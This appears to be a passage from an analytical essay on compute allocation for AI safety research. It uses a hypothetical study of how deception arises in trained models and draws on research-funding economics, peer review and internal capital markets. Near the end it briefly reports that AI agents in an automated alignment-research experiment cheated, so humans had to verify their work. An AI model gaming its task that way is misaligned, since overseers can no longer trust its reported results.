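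The team needs a smaller share of the cluster if it can save up unused time. Averaged over a year, the study uses only 42 GPUs. On a 1,000-GPU cluster with a budget like Ai2's, a team with 4.2% of the time could run it after waiting ten months, provided unused time carried over. If the accounts reset every month, the team would need 25.6% for two months, and a manager would have to take that from other projects. A fair-share queue would give the team almost no credit for waiting.

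Having its machines reclaimed would delay the project more than hardware failures would. At the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, a job on 256 GPUs would fail about 12 times in 60 days. With hourly checkpoints, the team would lose less than a day to those failures. But a pause like the one at Google in 2024 would last about three months, longer than all the computing in the study would take.

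Executives at OpenAI, Google and Meta have products to protect, while the people who allocate computing power at Chicago, INCITE and the Center for AI Safety do not. But the team could find 256 GPUs most easily at the companies. INCITE is the main exception, and in theory it is the best place for the study. A company lab would be much faster if one of its leaders cared about the answer.

Under Google Brain's old market, the team would have had no such leader to persuade. In the hypothetical lab with 10 accelerators per researcher, it would have needed the credits of about 26 people for almost nine weeks.

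### What long grants did for biologists

Little direct evidence exists on how compute rules affect discovery, but economists have studied research funding in some detail. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit, typically appoints biomedical researchers for five years and renews them at least once. It funds people instead of projects, so researchers can change direction. Its first review is lenient, and if it drops someone, it keeps paying them for two years while they look for other funding. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports a defined project for three to five years, and NIH's reviewers are much less forgiving of failure.

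In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on other grants, especially from NIH. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists in earlier funding, high-impact papers and other respects.

According to the study's preferred estimates, HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that ranked lower by citations than their own least successful earlier work. That combination suggests that the scientists took bigger risks, since choosing better scientists would not by itself produce more failures.

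The selection wasn't random, however, and weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. HHMI also gave its scientists a large research budget. It changed the length of support, the freedom to switch topics and the quality of feedback at once, so the study can't show the effect of a longer grant alone.

A three-year NIH grant, the shorter kind in this comparison, lasts twelve times as long as an OpenAI budget. Of the systems in the table, only INCITE's longest awards also last three years. Quarterly allocation is so far outside the range Azoulay and colleagues studied that their percentages can't be applied to it, though it would be surprising if the effect reversed.

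HHMI's rules also suggest that a lab could promise three years of GPUs to a team rather than to one experiment, so that the team could drop a bad idea and keep the GPUs. This could answer a good objection to long promises. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, opposes firm safety commitments by companies because researchers keep changing their minds about what helps. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he gave the example of adding alignment papers to a model's training data. Two or three years earlier many people favoured it, and now more would prefer to filter those papers out. A lab that promised its GPUs to one experiment could get stuck with a bad idea in the same way.

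A version of the two-year wind-down might cost even less. If managers lost interest after the third model, they could let the team finish the other three for about $370,000, instead of leaving half a series from which no one could learn anything.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

A committee can also stop the study before it starts. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or what other reviewers thought.

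Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference between the closest and most distant pairings was about one point on a ten-point scale. Reviewers and proposals were paired at random, so this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws.

The study measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. If that estimate stood alone, I would give it much less weight than the first result.

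The estimate uses 689 of the scores. Because nobody can assign novelty at random, it also depends on adjustments for topic, the author's record and features of the text. Without the adjustments, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues say they also can't rule out that very novel proposals may be worse on average. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that doubts about feasibility could account for less than half of the penalty.

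The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among more conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The deception study applies ordinary training methods to a question that many people already ask, so a committee might well like it. A team with an unfamiliar theory of how deception arises would face a greater risk of a low score.

The result on expertise matters when proposals from different fields compete. Safety specialists would probably find more faults in the six-model design than physicists would. This wouldn't put the design at a disadvantage in the Alignment Project if every proposal had reviewers who worked equally close to its subject. At INCITE, a safety proposal could lose to a rival if specialists reviewed it while the rival's reviewers worked further from the rival's subject.

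### Headquarters as an investor

Inside a company, the closest parallel is how headquarters divides money among divisions. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) explains why headquarters might do this better than a bank. A bank can refuse a loan, but headquarters controls the projects and can move money from one to another. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) quote Stein as writing that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition". If money is short and headquarters judges well, the firm becomes more valuable.

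GPUs fit Stein's model even better than money does in some ways, because a company can move them within days and see at once who has them. But the model's winners are the projects that most benefit the firm. If the deception study succeeds, much of the benefit goes to the public and to other AI companies, so executives could judge its prospects perfectly and still give its GPUs to a product.

Scharfstein and Stein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, show how headquarters might choose badly. In their model, managers of weak divisions lose little by neglecting their work to improve their outside job prospects. The chief executive then has to offer them more to stay, and does so through larger investment budgets instead of cash, so strong divisions subsidize weak ones. Google's offer of extra compute to Anna Goldie resembles that kind of compensation. But AI companies more broadly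 seem to do the opposite, moving compute from research groups to the teams behind the main products.

Both of these are theories. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) tested what happens to research when a company joins a conglomerate. It compared companies that merged with companies whose friendly mergers fell through for reasons unrelated to their R&D, such as the 1987 stock market crash. Research at the merged companies was about 60% less novel, as measured by citations to their patents. Mergers between companies in related businesses had no such effect. The drop was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of money between its divisions.

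Inventors left at similar rates in both groups, so the decline came mostly from people who stayed. Seru's explanation is that managers hesitate to start novel projects when headquarters can take the money away, and Andrew Dai's account of Google fits this. The 60% figure doesn't apply to safety research at Google, because patents are a poor measure of safety research and Google merged two AI labs it already owned.

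Conglomerates in Seru's study also did more research through alliances and joint ventures after a merger, perhaps to make up for the loss. An AI company could similarly pay outsiders to run long studies that it finds hard to protect internally. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is a small example, whatever its motive.

### Whether compute is what limits safety research

Better allocation rules, including the minimum shares in Gan's model, help only if safety researchers are short of compute, and not every team is.

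In early 2025, when Google DeepMind's main safety team was recruiting, a lack of compute was not holding up any of its projects. The team was much shorter of people, and estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same increase in compute. That December, Shah told Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas and that the hard part was implementing them. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to languages, and a change that improves safety can break something else, so his team needed a higher ratio of software engineers to researchers than before.

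This is strong evidence about one team, and it shows that not every safety researcher is waiting for GPUs. It is weaker evidence about projects like the deception study, because a team tends to plan work that fits the compute it expects. It can have enough for all its current projects while nobody proposes a larger one. Leike's complaint is equally direct evidence that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute.

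Published safety studies are often small. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models to be safer using material they generate themselves, ran all its experiments on two H100s. The deception study needs 128 times as many. But we would expect researchers with few GPUs to run small studies, so these examples can't show that a larger study would have been a waste. The size of the biggest safety experiments inside companies is harder to determine, because a figure like Anthropic's 6% doesn't break compute down by study.

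The evidence from citation counts is also inconclusive. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model papers that used more compute tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences. Well-funded groups have better-known authors as well as more GPUs, and either could raise their citation counts. A safety result can also be valuable without attracting many citations.

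Some outside testers of unreleased models now get days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Giving them 256 GPUs wouldn't help, because the model runs on the company's machines and only the company can raise the limit. Compute still matters to them, since larger tests of hacking ability are becoming too expensive to build. The deception study avoids the access problem by training its own models, but it needs far more GPUs to do so.

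Staff may cost more than compute even for that study. If five people work on it for a year at $300,000 each, they cost $1.5 million, about twice as much as the GPUs. A company that already employs those five people wastes their time if it saves on compute by making them wait. For a university with a capable doctoral student and four GPUs, compute is the scarcer resource.

AI agents are changing the balance because they turn compute into something like extra staff. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. According to Intelligibberish (2026), nine agents took five days and $18,000 to close 97% of the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days. Intelligibberish also reports that the agents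 cheated, so people still had to check their work. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models by itself to do better on public tests of deception and other failures.

The first experiment gave agents a problem with a score they could try to improve. The deception study has no such score, since its purpose is to find out what happens. Agents could still write much of its software, and might shorten the ten months of preparation. Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as capability research, as long as companies are willing to allocate compute to safety research. If he is right, a team that was short of people in 2025 could soon be short of GPUs.

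Agents can also waste the GPUs they get. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks on simulated GPUs that replay recordings of real runs. Without help, the agents used 52% of their GPU time for necessary work and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Telling them to hurry or to keep every GPU busy didn't fix this, but a purpose-built set of prompts and software removed more than 80% of the extra time. At the unaided rate, a team would need about 710,000 GPU-hours to get 368,640 useful ones. A fixed plan of six training runs should waste less, because most of its GPU time goes to runs the researchers chose in advance.
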